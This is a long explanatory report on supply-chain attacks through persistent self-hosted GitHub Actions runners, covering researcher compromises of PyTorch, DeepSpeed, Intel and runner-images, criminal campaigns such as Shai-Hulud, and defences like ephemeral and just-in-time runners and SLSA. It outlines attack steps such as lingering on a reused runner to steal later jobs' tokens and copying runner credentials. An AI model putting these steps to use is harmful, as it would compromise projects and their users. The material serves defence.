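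Stawinski advised projects with self-hosted runners on public repositories to require approval for every outside contributor, and called this a "no-brainer". PyTorch chose other controls instead. He found its fixes questionable, but he also says that he and Khan hadn't examined the new arrangement closely enough to have an opinion on it, so their disagreement with Meta is weaker evidence than it first appears. They had reasons for doubt, including the way PyTorch had handled Young's report, but they don't claim to have got in a second time. Meta may have meant only that it had closed the path they reported.

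Others thought GitHub should make the choice clearer to maintainers. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch*, proposed one button to approve a contributor's workflow just once and another to also allow that person's future runs. This would help maintainers who don't realise they are giving lasting permission. But the choice would also have to appear at the merge, or a maintainer who accepted a typo fix would still give that permission without noticing.

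### What PyTorch changed afterwards

After the attack, PyTorch wrote down the rules for its CI. The code change that added them, *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, doesn't mention Khan and Stawinski, but several of the rules correspond to things they did.

| What the researchers did | PyTorch's later rule |
|---|---|
| Ran workflows without approval after fixing a typo | People who aren't members of the project need approval for workflow runs |
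| Waited on a persistent runner for a later job | Release builds, uploads and merges run only on ephemeral runners |
| Started a workflow on their own branch to obtain stored credentials | Upload jobs run only from protected branches, and PyTorch doesn't rely on GitHub's ordinary repository secrets |
| Edited a release on GitHub | PyTorch doesn't publish ready-built programs on GitHub's releases page, because anyone with write permission can overwrite them |

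PyTorch uses "ephemeral runner" to mean a machine that it gets from the cloud for one build and returns when the build finishes. Registering the same machine again for each job therefore wouldn't satisfy PyTorch's rule.

The approval rule seems to go further than what PyTorch had done when Stawinski wrote his post, since he reported that the project had decided against requiring approval for previous contributors. Correcting a typo is no longer enough to avoid approval, because it doesn't make somebody a member. But maintainers would have many runs to approve if only a few people were exempt, so PyTorch readily gives write permission to regular contributors. Somebody who spends months making useful changes could still end up able to run code without approval.

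For that reason PyTorch limits what write permission allows. Only administrators and the merging bot can add code to the main branch or the release branches, and the bot first checks that the right people have reviewed the change. To protect the bot's credentials, PyTorch runs merges on ephemeral runners and in a deployment environment, a GitHub feature that lets a project release certain secrets only to jobs that meet its conditions. For uploads, one condition is that the job comes from a protected branch. The researchers' trick with the weekly workflow would fail there, because they had started it from a branch they had just created.

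PyTorch also keeps the credentials for uploading its finished packages out of GitHub, so each release requires an extra manual step. It builds each release from scratch, without the shared build cache that speeds up its ordinary CI. This is much slower, but an attacker who had altered the cache could otherwise get those changes into a release.

PyTorch says it still uses persistent runners for some everyday testing, citing availability and efficient use of its machines. Its document acknowledges that outsiders can exploit these runners, so PyTorch keeps valuable credentials away from them.

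That leaves the job token, which every job gets anyway. A job token was the first useful credential that Khan and Stawinski stole, and the written rules don't limit what job tokens can do. PyTorch may well have reduced their permissions in the workflows. If it hasn't, a program on a persistent runner could still steal a token that can write to the repository, although the rules about merges and releases would restrict what a thief could do with it.

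A written rule also doesn't prove that every workflow follows it. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for version 2.6.0 still contained the same rules. Meanwhile, the developer seemethere, in *[RFC] Refreshable GHA runner environments*, wanted to go further, citing "the insecurity of long running non-ephemeral instances" and proposing to give every job an environment that nothing else would use. These environments would be containers that could run on any Linux machine, including machines that PyTorch couldn't simply return to the cloud.

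PyTorch's current practice is less clear. Some time after writing the rules, PyTorch announced on its CI dashboard that it was removing the "ephemeral" variants from the file that lists its runner types, without giving a reason. It might have made single-use machines the default and no longer needed a separate label for them, or it might have stopped offering them. Exceeds AI, which publishes summaries of engineers' work, describes one engineer in April 2026 helping PyTorch adopt Actions Runner Controller (ARC), GitHub's software for creating runners on demand. That fits the first explanation better, but a summary of one person's work is weak evidence of how such a large project runs its tests.

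## How common are such runners, and have criminals used them?

The attacks on GitHub and PyTorch show how much damage an attacker can do to a project through a persistent runner, but not how many other projects have one. Researchers have to estimate that from what projects make public, mainly the logs of past jobs and the workflow files.

### Counting runners from public logs

Between about 4 and 8 July 2024, Khan and Stawinski scanned public repositories for self-hosted runners. They divided the repositories that had such runners into four groups by number of stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Repositories in the lowest group had up to 50 stars, and those in the highest had 1,000 to 5,000. Within each group, they separated persistent runners from ephemeral ones.

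The results appear in a bar chart with no totals and a scale that ends at 350 repositories. The chart covers four groups and two kinds of runner, so it has at most eight bars and can't represent more than 2,800 repositories. Charting software usually ends a scale just above the tallest bar, so the tallest bar here probably represents about 300.

Khan and Stawinski don't explain in their slides how they chose which repositories to scan, so we can't use their chart to estimate what share of public projects have persistent runners. The chart also leaves out projects with more than 5,000 stars, such as DeepSpeed, a Microsoft project they attacked, which had 33,000.

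Anyone can download the run logs of a public repository. For a job on a self-hosted runner, the log gives the runner's name, the labels the job requested and the permissions of the job's token. Vincent describes two signs that a runner is persistent. The same runner name may appear in several jobs, or the standard checkout step may report that it is cleaning an existing copy of the repository, which a new machine shouldn't have. A tool called gato automates this search. Vincent ran it on Next.js, a popular web framework, and it reported a persistent runner named "nextjs-hel1-6".

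Both signs can mislead. If the university lab reset its virtual machine after every job to a saved copy that included the runner's registration, every job would run under the same name. A scan would probably count the runner as persistent, although each job started on a clean disk. If the copy also included the project's code, to speed up builds, the cleaning message would appear too. A scan could also miss a persistent runner if the lab registered its old server under a new name for each job and deleted the project's folder in between. The logs would look like those of a fresh machine, but a program hidden elsewhere on the disk would still be there.

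A scan of public logs also misses private repositories, where some open-source projects keep their self-hosted runners because they think a public repository would be too dangerous. And outsiders can't reach some of the persistent runners that a scan does find, because the project requires approval for every outside contributor.

Earlier estimates were much higher. In January 2024, the security news site OODA Loop (2024) reported researchers' warning that tens of thousands of public repositories were vulnerable through self-hosted runners. *Firms Potentially Exposed to Supply Chain Compromise Attack*, from RH-ISAC, an industry group for retail and hospitality companies, put the number in the thousands, apparently based on the same research. The July chart is closer to the lower estimate. But the estimates may count different things, since an organisation can open one runner to hundreds of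 repositories, and a scan of logs finds only the repositories that have used it.

Between July 2023 and February 2024, Khan and Stawinski also searched for such weaknesses in public repositories covered by bug bounty programmes. They say they submitted more than 20 reports, but they don't say how many projects they checked and found safe.

### What workflow files leave out

Newer academic studies cover far more workflows, but they rely mostly on the workflow files. These can show that a job is set to run on a self-hosted machine, but not whether anyone wipes the machine afterwards.

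Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared nine programs that check workflow files for security weaknesses, using 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories belonging to nine large technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia. They grouped the programs' rules into ten kinds of weakness, and running jobs on a self-hosted or reused machine isn't one of them. In their introduction to GitHub Actions, they write that each job runs in "a fresh virtual machine (VM) or container", which is untrue of a persistent runner.

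*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also describes every job as running on a fresh virtual machine. The researchers examined 1.9 million changes to workflow files in 24,238 projects, using a scanner called zizmor to find the changes that removed a weakness. This method can't detect when an owner starts wiping a runner after every job, because that doesn't require editing the workflow file.

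Some scanners warn about self-hosted runners. OpenRewrite's *Find usage of self-hosted runners* describes a rule based on one of zizmor's checks, and Datadog, a monitoring company, has a similar rule rated medium severity. Both rules check which runner the workflow file requests, so they would give the lab the same warning whether it wiped its server after every job or never did. A search for the label "self-hosted" can also miss a self-hosted runner. The Haskell project's workflow used that label, but Scroll's used only "pse-runner".

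Workflow files are better evidence of whether a job's token would be worth stealing. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed don't specify the job token's permissions. The study assumes that these tokens can write to everything, but some will be read-only, because newer repositories can have a read-only default that doesn't appear in the workflow file.

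The count also depends heavily on the scanner. On the 2,722 workflows that Fares and colleagues collected, one scanner reported 47 cases of excessive permissions and another reported 2,349, because the second flagged every workflow that didn't declare permissions at the top. The researchers then read 54 of the workflows and found excessive permissions in 31 (57%). They chose the 54 for variety, so the percentage is only a rough guide, but it suggests that job tokens often have excessive permissions, even at companies that can afford good security teams.

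Ma and colleagues looked at another condition for the theft, which is that the checkout step leaves the job token on disk. In projects that had fixed this on their main branch, 93.6% of the release branches that still had the workflow lacked the fix. Projects use release branches to maintain versions that people already use, so jobs on these branches are attractive to a thief who wants to alter published software.

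### Other projects that researchers got into

Khan and Stawinski also got into DeepSpeed, an open-source library that makes training AI models more efficient. As at PyTorch, they used a typo fix and a malicious pull request. This put them on a runner connected to Microsoft's internal network, with a foothold in Active Directory, the system many companies use to manage accounts and computers. According to their slides, this "opens the door" to reaching other machines with a developer's privileges.

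Khan and Stawinski saw a wider pattern in AI projects. These often need self-hosted machines for computing power, and their engineers take shortcuts because they are under pressure to work quickly. PyTorch and DeepSpeed fit this explanation, but Khan and Stawinski were looking for projects that paid bounties, so their examples don't show that AI projects are worse than others.

Khan's attack on Intel in 2024 didn't need a typo fix, because an Intel project used pull_request_target to run tests on outsiders' code. The test job had a personal access token with every permission selected. Khan could use this token to approve workflows, which got him onto a persistent runner. The runner was useful because it connected to GitHub from an internet address on Intel's approved list.

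From there he found a repository that every Intel employee could change. One of its secrets was a token for an automated account with administrator rights over all of Intel's GitHub organisations. Khan says he could have deleted those organisations, which held more than 120,000 repositories. He doesn't describe waiting on the runner for later jobs' tokens, and the credentials he used were all long-lived. In two Intel organisations, 79% of the active personal access tokens had no expiry date.

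At Scroll and the Haskell language server, Vincent stopped before trying to stay on the machines or take any tokens. He found the same weakness in several other repositories. He also lists TensorFlow, Google's machine learning toolkit, alongside PyTorch and GitHub's runner-images as a recent example of a project compromised this way, but doesn't describe what happened there.

Praetorian's 2022 *From Self-Hosted GitHub Runner to Self-Hosted Backdoor* describes the earliest of these attacks, which targeted a company's private repositories. The attackers were a red team, a group that a company hires to attack it as a criminal would. They had found a personal access token for one of the company's automated accounts. In the repositories that this token gave access to, they found a more powerful token for the same account in an old version of some code.

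The company had put all its self-hosted runners in one pool that any repository could use, so the team needed only one repository with a working workflow. They created a branch there and changed the workflow to request a self-hosted runner. The runner's account could control Docker, which let them become administrator of the machine and leave a container running after the job ended. From there they gained what they call substantial access to the company's internal network.

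Approval rules for fork pull requests didn't matter here, because the team used a token that could already change the code. GitHub's advice to attach self-hosted runners only to private repositories wouldn't have stopped them either. Praetorian recommended treating permission to run a job on a runner as permission to run jobs for every repository that shares the runner.

All these researchers gained access to self-hosted runners or showed that they could, but only the published accounts of the runner-images and PyTorch attacks describe taking a credential from a later job.

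### The worm that installed its own runners

Criminals have used self-hosted runners too, though the best-documented case worked differently. *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors* (Pellitteri and Lo Prete, 2026) explains what the npm worm Shai-Hulud 2.0 did in November 2025.

The worm infected the machines of developers who installed npm packages containing it. If it found a GitHub token there with enough permissions, it used the token to create a new public repository. It then obtained a registration token from GitHub, installed GitHub's standard runner application in a hidden folder and registered the machine as a runner named SHA1HULUD for the new repository.

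The worm also added a workflow that ran whenever somebody posted in the repository's discussion forum. The attackers deliberately made the workflow handle the post's text unsafely, so they could run a command on the infected machine by including it in a post. The machine only had to contact GitHub, which looks normal on a developer's computer. Because the repository was public, other GitHub users could probably have posted commands there too. These repositories were easy to find because the worm gave them all the same description.

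Suppose the worm had infected a laptop at the university lab. The laptop would have become a runner for the attackers' repository, but GitHub wouldn't have sent it the lab's release job because it wasn't registered as a runner for the lab. The attackers could have taken the credentials already on the laptop and given it further commands, but they would have found the lab's publishing key only if somebody had stored it there. In the theft described earlier, the lab's own server remains the lab's runner, so the thief gets a new token with each new job.

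Khan's attack on GitHub combined the two methods, because the machines he had registered as his own runners still took jobs from runner-images. Shai-Hulud could have reached the same position by infecting a machine that was already a persistent runner. That may have happened, since builds also install npm packages, but Pellitteri and Lo Prete don't report a case.

Datadog Security Labs analysed Shai-Hulud code and found a module for collecting secrets from GitHub Actions runners. But such a module can be useful to criminals even if the runner is never reused, because the job that installs the infected package may have secrets of its own.

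The backdoor stopped working when the infected machine restarted, because the worm hadn't set the runner to start again. Pellitteri and Lo Prete recommend that organisations list their registered runners and look for ones they don't recognise. That list might not include a Shai-Hulud runner, though, because the worm created each repository under the account whose token it had stolen, which could be a developer's personal account.

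### What criminals did in 2026

Criminals stole CI secrets on a large scale in 2026, usually without needing a reused runner. They took over GitHub accounts or tokens, added a workflow to every repository they could change, and used the new job to collect the secrets. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for leaked secrets, counted 3,325 secrets stolen in an earlier campaign of this kind, GhostAction, in September 2025.

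A campaign called wfx-loot began on 10 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to test whether they could write to 61,764 repositories. Their program ran in more than 1,800 of these and sent them secrets and cloud credentials. The attackers then reversed their changes and deleted the logs within a minute.

AndreyEx's Russian-language account, *Хакеры взломали 4800 аккаунтов GitHub, чтобы украсть учетные данные*, adds that the program looked for cloud credentials that self-hosted runners can get from the cloud service they run on. These credentials belong to the machine, so a malicious job can take them even if it is the first job to run there.

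The security company Wiz had tracked the Gheist campaign since September and recovered more than 13,500 branches that the attackers had planted using over 850 compromised accounts. On 19 October, the attackers updated one version of their tool with a job that searched self-hosted runners for tokens and keys and used Docker to reach the rest of the machine's files, according to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026).

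This is closer to the danger of persistent runners, since a machine that has run hundreds of jobs is more likely than a new one to have a forgotten key on it. But the job looked for what was already on the machine, and neither account of the campaign mentions a program left behind to wait for later jobs. Wiz also described the job as "buggy", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*, so it may not have collected much.

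Gheist was also an early test of the hold that GitHub introduced in July for suspicious workflow runs. Every Gheist run that Wiz examined in a public repository was still waiting for approval. GitHub doesn't apply the hold to private repositories, where Wiz saw the attackers' workflows run to completion. Many self-hosted runners serve private repositories, as GitHub recommends, so the hold doesn't protect those runners from an attacker with a stolen token.

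In another campaign, prt-scan, criminals did leave a program waiting for credentials. HEAL Security, a site that collects security news, reports that the program checked every two seconds for ten minutes for secrets that later steps of the same job loaded. This could work even on a fresh machine, because all the steps of a job run on the same machine. On a persistent runner, a program like this could also catch the next job's secrets if it survived the clean-up, but HEAL Security doesn't report that this happened.

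A brief search of incident reports from 2026 found no confirmed case of criminals stealing a later job's credentials from a victim's reused runner. One likely reason is that criminals have easier options. Someone with a stolen token that can change a repository can start a job and take its secrets within seconds. A program hidden on a persistent runner may have to wait days for a useful job and could be found in the meantime.

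Such a theft would also be hard to confirm. Changes made with a stolen job token look like the work of the project's own automation, and the thief may be able to delete the logs, as Khan did at GitHub. In 2022, Praetorian found that organisations on GitHub's cheaper Team plan got no audit record when somebody copied their code, and couldn't see the records of workflow runs. The hidden program might be the best remaining evidence, but quickly rebuilding the machine, as Elastic advises, will destroy that evidence unless somebody copies the disk first.

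## How do ephemeral and just-in-time runners work?

If a runner takes only one job, an outsider cannot use it to steal a later job's credentials. In September 2021, GitHub began letting owners register ephemeral runners, which take a single job. In June 2023, it added just-in-time registration, which puts fewer credentials on the machine. GitHub removes both kinds of runner from its records after the job, but the owner still has to clean or destroy the machine.

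### Registering a runner for one job

An owner can write a script that destroys an ordinary runner as soon as its job ends. GitHub's security guidance warns that this may work less well than intended, because nothing guarantees that the runner takes only one job. GitHub treats a runner as available once it finishes a job, so GitHub could send it another before the script destroys the machine.

To set up an ephemeral runner, the owner registers the machine with a registration token as usual, but adds an option that marks the runner as ephemeral. GitHub sends the runner one job and then deletes its entry. In its announcement, GitHub recommended the feature to owners who "need each job to run on a clean image", and said that removing the runner allowed them to do any work the machine needed afterwards.

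The lab with the graphics card could do this on its existing server, with a script that wipes the disk after each job, as GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* suggests. But GitHub doesn't check that the wipe happened. If the script failed and the server registered again anyway, GitHub would send it the next job with the last job's files still on the disk.

### Keeping the registration token off the machine

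An ephemeral runner registers with a token that lasts an hour, and anyone who has the token can add a runner. The one-job limit is an option chosen at registration, so someone who stole the token could register a runner without that limit.

Suppose the lab switches to new virtual machines and gives each one a registration token in its start-up script, which leaves a copy in a file. The outsider's job reads the file, and the outsider uses the token to register their own computer as one of the lab's runners. The lab destroys the virtual machine after the job, as planned, but GitHub may now send the release job, with the publishing key, to the outsider's computer.

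The danger is greater if the lab puts a personal access token on each machine so that the machine can request its own registration tokens, because a personal access token can do much more than add runners.

Just-in-time registration avoids this by registering the runner from a machine that doesn't run jobs. The owner runs a service there that asks GitHub's API to create a runner. In GitHub's example, the request specifies the runner's name, group and labels. GitHub creates the entry immediately, before any machine has connected, and lists the runner as offline. It also returns an encoded configuration, which the service passes to a new machine. That machine uses the configuration to start the runner application and never receives a registration token.

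The configuration is also a credential. Depot's *GitHub Actions Runner architecture*, published by a company that sells build services, explains that the configuration contains the addresses of GitHub's services and a private key. The runner signs a request with the key, and GitHub's service replies with an access token that lets the runner collect its job. Anyone who intercepted the configuration on its way to the machine could presumably pose as the runner and take that job, so the owner needs a private way to deliver it. A malicious job gains much less by stealing the configuration from the machine, because by then the runner has already received its only job.

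GitHub said that just-in-time runners improve security by "limiting the exposure of long lived credentials". The size of the improvement depends on the owner's previous setup. kichik (2023), who works on a tool for setting up runners, mainly wanted the change to simplify the code. kichik expected little security benefit, because the tool already used a separate service to fetch registration tokens and its runners had no permissions. But that service passed the registration token to the runner, so a just-in-time configuration would still have replaced a token that can add more runners with one that can't.

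### One job on a virtual machine

Microsoft Azure's *GitHub Actions Runner* explains how to use virtual machines from a system called Blip as just-in-time runners. A controller program assigns the machines from a pool.

If the lab used Blip for its releases, it would first create a personal access token and store it where the controller can read it. It would also list the repositories the controller should watch. A release would then go like this:

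1. A maintainer starts the release workflow, and the job waits in GitHub's queue. The publishing key is still with GitHub.
2. The controller, which regularly checks GitHub for waiting jobs, finds the release job and reserves a virtual machine for it. It uses the personal access token to get a just-in-time configuration from GitHub.
3. The controller logs in to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection and starts the runner application with the configuration. The virtual machine now has the configuration, but the personal access token stays with the controller.
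4. The runner application connects to GitHub, which sends it the job, the job token and the publishing key. Any code in the job can now get at the token and the key.
5. The job ends. The job token expires, and GitHub removes the runner from its records. The publishing key remains valid.
6. The controller releases the virtual machine.

Whoever sets up such a system has to make sure that releasing a virtual machine destroys it, rather than returning it to the pool as the job left it.

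Blip also ends every runner's virtual machine after 30 minutes, even if the job hasn't finished. That limits how long malware can stay on a runner, but it rules out the long jobs that lead some teams to host their own runners.

The lab still has a powerful, long-lived credential in this arrangement. Blip's personal access token needs permission to administer every repository that Blip serves, which is far more access than a release job's token has. The lab is safer because the token is on the controller, which doesn't run strangers' code, but the lab must now protect the controller at least as carefully as the publishing key.

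### One job in a Kubernetes cluster

Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, each holding one container or a few that work together. ARC, GitHub's software for creating runners on demand, puts each runner in its own pod.

GitHub's *About Actions Runner Controller* explains the process. When the owner installs Actions Runner Controller (ARC), its controller registers a runner scale set (a group of runners that jobs can request by name) with GitHub. The controller then starts a small program called the listener, which opens a connection to GitHub and keeps it open. GitHub can then announce a waiting job immediately, and the owner doesn't have to allow outside connections to the cluster.

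When GitHub announces a job, the listener checks whether the owner's limits allow another runner. If they do, it accepts the job and sends Kubernetes a request to increase the number of runners. The controller requests a just-in-time configuration from GitHub and creates a pod, retrying up to five times if the pod fails. The runner application in the pod uses the configuration to register, opens its own connection to GitHub and receives the job. During the job it sends logs and the job's status back to GitHub. After the job, the controller checks with GitHub whether the runner can be deleted, and deletes it if so.

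ARC divides the credentials among its parts:

| Part of ARC | What it does | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Gets configurations from GitHub; creates and deletes runner pods | The owner's long-lived GitHub credential; a Kubernetes account that can manage the runners |
| Listener | Waits for jobs and changes the number of runners | A login to GitHub Actions; a Kubernetes account that can change that number |
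| Runner pod | Runs one job | The just-in-time configuration, the job token and the secrets that the job uses; normally a Kubernetes account with no permissions |

In GitHub's set-up example, the owner stores the long-lived credential in the same part of the cluster as the runner pods. A job normally can't get it from Kubernetes, because the pod's account isn't allowed to read anything there. But if the owner turns on ARC's "kubernetes" mode, which lets a runner start other pods, GitHub's software gives the runner pod an account that does have permissions. An owner who uses that mode has to check what else the account can reach.

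The owner can give the controller either a personal access token or a GitHub App, which is an identity that GitHub issues to a piece of software. A token needs full administrative rights over an organisation to add runners there, while an App needs only permission to manage the organisation's runners. GitHub recommends an App for runners that serve a repository or an organisation. For runners that serve a whole enterprise, it requires a classic personal access token, though it tells projects never to use these tokens in their workflows. The enterprise token can have a narrower scope that covers managing runners.

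Every pod starts from an image that the owner maintains, so a new runner may have old software on it. The runner application normally updates itself, but in a container the update is lost with the pod, and the next pod has to repeat it. Owners can turn off these updates and add new versions to the image themselves. They then have 30 days to install each new version before GitHub stops sending them jobs, though GitHub stops immediately if the update is a critical security fix. This rule covers only the runner application. GitHub's basic image contains little else, and the owner also has to update the compilers and other tools that the lab's builds would need.

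Deleting the runner also deletes its log files, which might show what a malicious job did. GitHub therefore recommends that owners arrange to copy these logs to external storage before using single-use runners in production.

### Why not scale up persistent runners?

ARC and Blip both autoscale, meaning they add and remove runners as demand changes. Owners without Kubernetes can build their own autoscaler with GitHub's free Runner Scale Set Client, which handles communication with GitHub but leaves the owner to create and destroy the machines. They can also have GitHub notify their own software about each job through webhooks, which are automatic messages sent to a web address. GitHub introduced the webhook for this purpose alongside ephemeral runners in 2021, but it now suggests its newer tools for large volumes of jobs because webhook messages can arrive late.

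An owner could also autoscale persistent runners, but GitHub advises against it, partly for reliability. Suppose the lab has five persistent cloud machines by day and wants two at night. Its autoscaler begins to shut down an idle machine just as GitHub sends that machine a job. If the runner never picks it up, GitHub puts the job back in the queue after 60 seconds. But if the runner has already started the job, it fails partway through, and if it was a release job, the lab might have to work out which files it had published.

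An ephemeral runner can't receive another job after it finishes its first, so the owner can safely shut it down. GitHub also argues that ephemeral runners let the owner give each job a clean environment, which protects sensitive material left by earlier jobs and reduces the risk that a compromised runner will receive more jobs.

Autoscaling persistent runners doesn't give the same protection, even though it adds and removes machines. In the lab's case, two of the five machines run through the night. If the autoscaler always keeps the same two, a program hidden on one of them could stay there for months.

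### How much does the owner replace?

GitHub wants each just-in-time runner to start clean, because reused hardware can expose information. What "clean" means depends on how much of the old machine the owner discards.

| What is new for each job | What goes | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| The runner application's process and its registration | The entry in GitHub's records | Everything on the disk, and any program that escaped the clean-up |
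| A container on a shared host | Files and programs inside the container | The host, including any folder it shares with the container |
| A virtual machine | The whole simulated computer, with its disk and operating system | The physical host, and the image that new machines start from |
| The software on the physical machine | The operating system and everything on the disk | Software stored in the machine's own components |

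Restarting the runner application with a new registration stops almost none of the outsider's methods, because the altered compiler, the scheduled task and the login key would still be there for the next job.

Deleting a container removes any of these that the job left inside it. But containers on the same host share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A malicious job that exploits a kernel flaw can get out of its container and leave a program on the host. The job doesn't need a flaw if the owner or the workflow has given the container access to part of the host's disk, as Vincent found on the Haskell project's runner. ARC's pods usually share the host's kernel in this way. GitHub's sample image lets a job become administrator inside its own container without a password, so security depends heavily on the barrier between container and host.

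A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a malicious job would need to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines to reach the host. That software gives the job much less to attack than a shared kernel does.

Wiping a physical machine between jobs removes everything on its disk, including anything that escaped from a virtual machine onto the host. The wipe has to start from outside the installed operating system, because a malicious program with full control of that system could interfere with a wipe run from inside it. If jobs run directly on the hardware, a malicious one with administrator's rights may be able to alter the software inside components such as the network card, which wiping the disk doesn't touch. A virtual machine would usually keep the job away from those components. So wiping the hardware replaces more than starting a new virtual machine does, but isn't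 always safer. An owner with a very valuable release key could run each job in a new virtual machine and also rebuild the host regularly.

Like GitHub, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, advises against self-hosted runners for public repositories. For projects that use them anyway, OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends ephemeral runners, such as container-based ones. PyTorch's rule for releases is stricter because it requires a cloud machine that the project returns after the build.

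### What the SLSA standard requires

The best-known standard for build systems, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), limits what one build may do to another. SLSA is a set of guidelines agreed by the software industry, currently at version 1.2, that rates builds at three levels. Level 1 requires the builder to supply provenance, a record of how the software was made. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign that record. Level 3 adds protection against tampering during the build, and SLSA's *Build* recommends it for most software releases.

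At level 3, SLSA requires that one build be unable to "persist or influence the build environment of a subsequent build", even when both belong to the same project. It adds that "an ephemeral build environment MUST be provisioned for each build". At the lab, the outsider's pull request and the release job belong to the same repository, so separating the lab's projects from each other wouldn't help.

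SLSA defines a build environment as the context in which a build runs, which can be a machine, a container or a virtual machine, so the rule does not require a new machine. A container on an old server can meet it if the container prevents one build from affecting the next. The lab's server, with a new registration for each job but the same disk, would fail it.

A new machine can also fail to protect builds if they use a shared cache that a malicious job can alter. PyTorch avoids this risk by building its releases without one. SLSA forbids such tampering at level 3, and its test is that the output must be identical with or without the cache.

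Level 3 also applies to builds that run at the same time. Two new containers on one host would not meet it if a job in one could change the memory of a build in the other. A job must also be unable to read the key that the build service uses to sign its provenance, because anyone who stole the key could sign a false record for a malicious program.

SLSA's rules apply to the build service, which only has to make sure that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". The service doesn't have to prevent a project from taking risks, and SLSA explicitly allows a build to pass work to a self-hosted runner outside the part of the system that the rating covers. A project could therefore have a level 3 rating for a release even if it built part of that release on a persistent runner.

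SLSA lets organisations assess themselves or use an outside auditor. Its suggested questions include what prevents a malicious build from influencing later ones, and how long a compromised build environment could stay active. A compromised Blip environment could stay active for up to 30 minutes, as long as releasing a virtual machine really does destroy it, while a compromised persistent runner could stay active for years.

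None of this proves that a new machine started from a good image. If an attacker had altered the image, every machine made from it would be compromised, however quickly the owner destroyed each one. A draft addition to SLSA addresses this by having the computer that hosts a build environment attest to the environment's initial state at startup. The build service would then record which environment it used for each build.

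## What do single-use runners stop, and what do they not?

A single-use runner on a fresh machine runs only one job, so the outsider at the lab couldn't wait there for later jobs and steal their tokens the way Khan and Stawinski did at PyTorch. But outsiders' code still runs on the machine, and some things that jobs share outlast it, including stored build files and the credentials that create runners.

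### The PyTorch attack on fresh machines

Suppose that in the summer of 2023 PyTorch had run every self-hosted job on a new virtual machine, registered for that job only, and had changed nothing else.

| What the researchers did | With a fresh machine for each job | What else addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed a typo to become contributors | Still works | Approval for every outside contributor |
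| Ran their code on three kinds of self-hosted runner | Still works | The same approval; restrictions on which workflows may use a runner |
| Installed a second runner application to control the machines | Works until the job ends | A time limit that the job can't change |
| Copied a write token from a later job | Fails, because no later job arrives | Read-only tokens for jobs that don't need to write |
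| Edited the title of a release | Fails for lack of a write token | Write permission only in the release job |
| Started other workflows to get personal access tokens and AWS keys | Fails for lack of a write token | Secrets that GitHub releases only to protected branches |

The fresh machine directly prevents only one of the researchers' steps, copying a later job's token. The remaining steps fail because they all needed that token. The token from the researchers' own job was read-only because the job came from a fork.

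PyTorch's weekly workflow ran on a GitHub-hosted machine, and the researchers still got two personal access tokens from it. If they had found a write token elsewhere, such as on a maintainer's infected laptop, they could have done this without using a self-hosted runner. The criminals behind wfx-loot and Gheist started from stolen accounts and tokens.

An attacker with a stolen token doesn't need every permission for this. At PyTorch, the researchers used the permission to manage workflow runs. In the runner-images repository, Khan and Stawinski explain, permission to change the repository's contents would have been enough, because a different kind of event triggered the workflow with the valuable secret. Removing only one of these permissions may leave the other attack possible.

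### How many tokens does each kind of runner expose?

To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose a persistent runner handles 40 jobs a day, a quarter of them have tokens with write permission, and an outsider's program stays on the machine for five days, as long as Khan stayed on one of GitHub's.

40 jobs × ¼ × 5 days = 50 write tokens

The program could also take the read-only tokens of the other 150 jobs and any secrets that the 200 jobs use. A fresh machine exposes only what GitHub gave to the outsider's own job. For an ordinary fork pull request, that is one read-only token, with no write tokens or secrets.

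Wiping the persistent runner every night instead would cut the 50 write tokens to 10 at most, but the outsider may need only one. Some of the tokens would be less useful than others, since a token that can only post comments also counts as a write token here, but ten would still give the outsider many chances.

The fresh machine's count of zero exposed write tokens also depends on how the outsider's job started. If a badly written pull_request_target workflow started it, the job would have its own write token. The persistent runner would then expose 51 write tokens and the fresh machine would expose one. That one token might be enough to start another workflow and collect its secrets.

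### Why wiping the machine isn't enough

The calculation assumes that both the machine and its registration last for one job. If the university lab instead kept one registration and reset its virtual machine to a saved copy after every job, the disk would be clean, but the lab would still be exposed to a different kind of theft.

A runner keeps credentials on its disk that identify it to GitHub. *Hijacking GitHub runners to compromise the organization* (Vincent, 2024) showed that someone who copies these credentials can pose as the runner from another computer and receive its jobs, including the job tokens and secrets. GitHub allows each runner only one session at a time, so the attacker first has to end the existing session, which crashes the real runner.

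At the lab, the outsider's job could copy these credentials before the reset. The reset restores the same credentials from the saved copy, so the outsider's copy would still be valid, and the outsider could use it to collect the release job from home. With a single-use registration, GitHub removes the runner from its records after the job, so the copied credentials no longer match any runner.

### What outsiders' code can still do

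With single-use runners, the lab would still be running a stranger's code inside its own network. GitHub's list of the risks of untrusted workflows, which adnanthekhan quotes, includes malicious programs, escape from the runner's sandbox, access to the machine's network, and dangerous data left on the machine. Single-use runners address the last of these risks. They wouldn't have prevented the researchers' first foothold in Microsoft's network through DeepSpeed, because that came from the runner's location inside the network.

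The foothold would have been shorter, but perhaps not by much. A single-use runner lasts as long as its job, and an outsider who can edit the workflow can partly control how long the job runs, up to GitHub's limit of five days. If the outsider's code spreads to another computer on the network during that time, destroying the runner won't remove it from that computer.

The owner can set a time limit from outside the job, as Blip does when it ends every virtual machine after 30 minutes. Network rules can also restrict a runner to the servers a build needs. It's safer still to run outsiders' pull requests only on GitHub's machines, which are outside the owner's network. Stawinski recommended this after the PyTorch attack.

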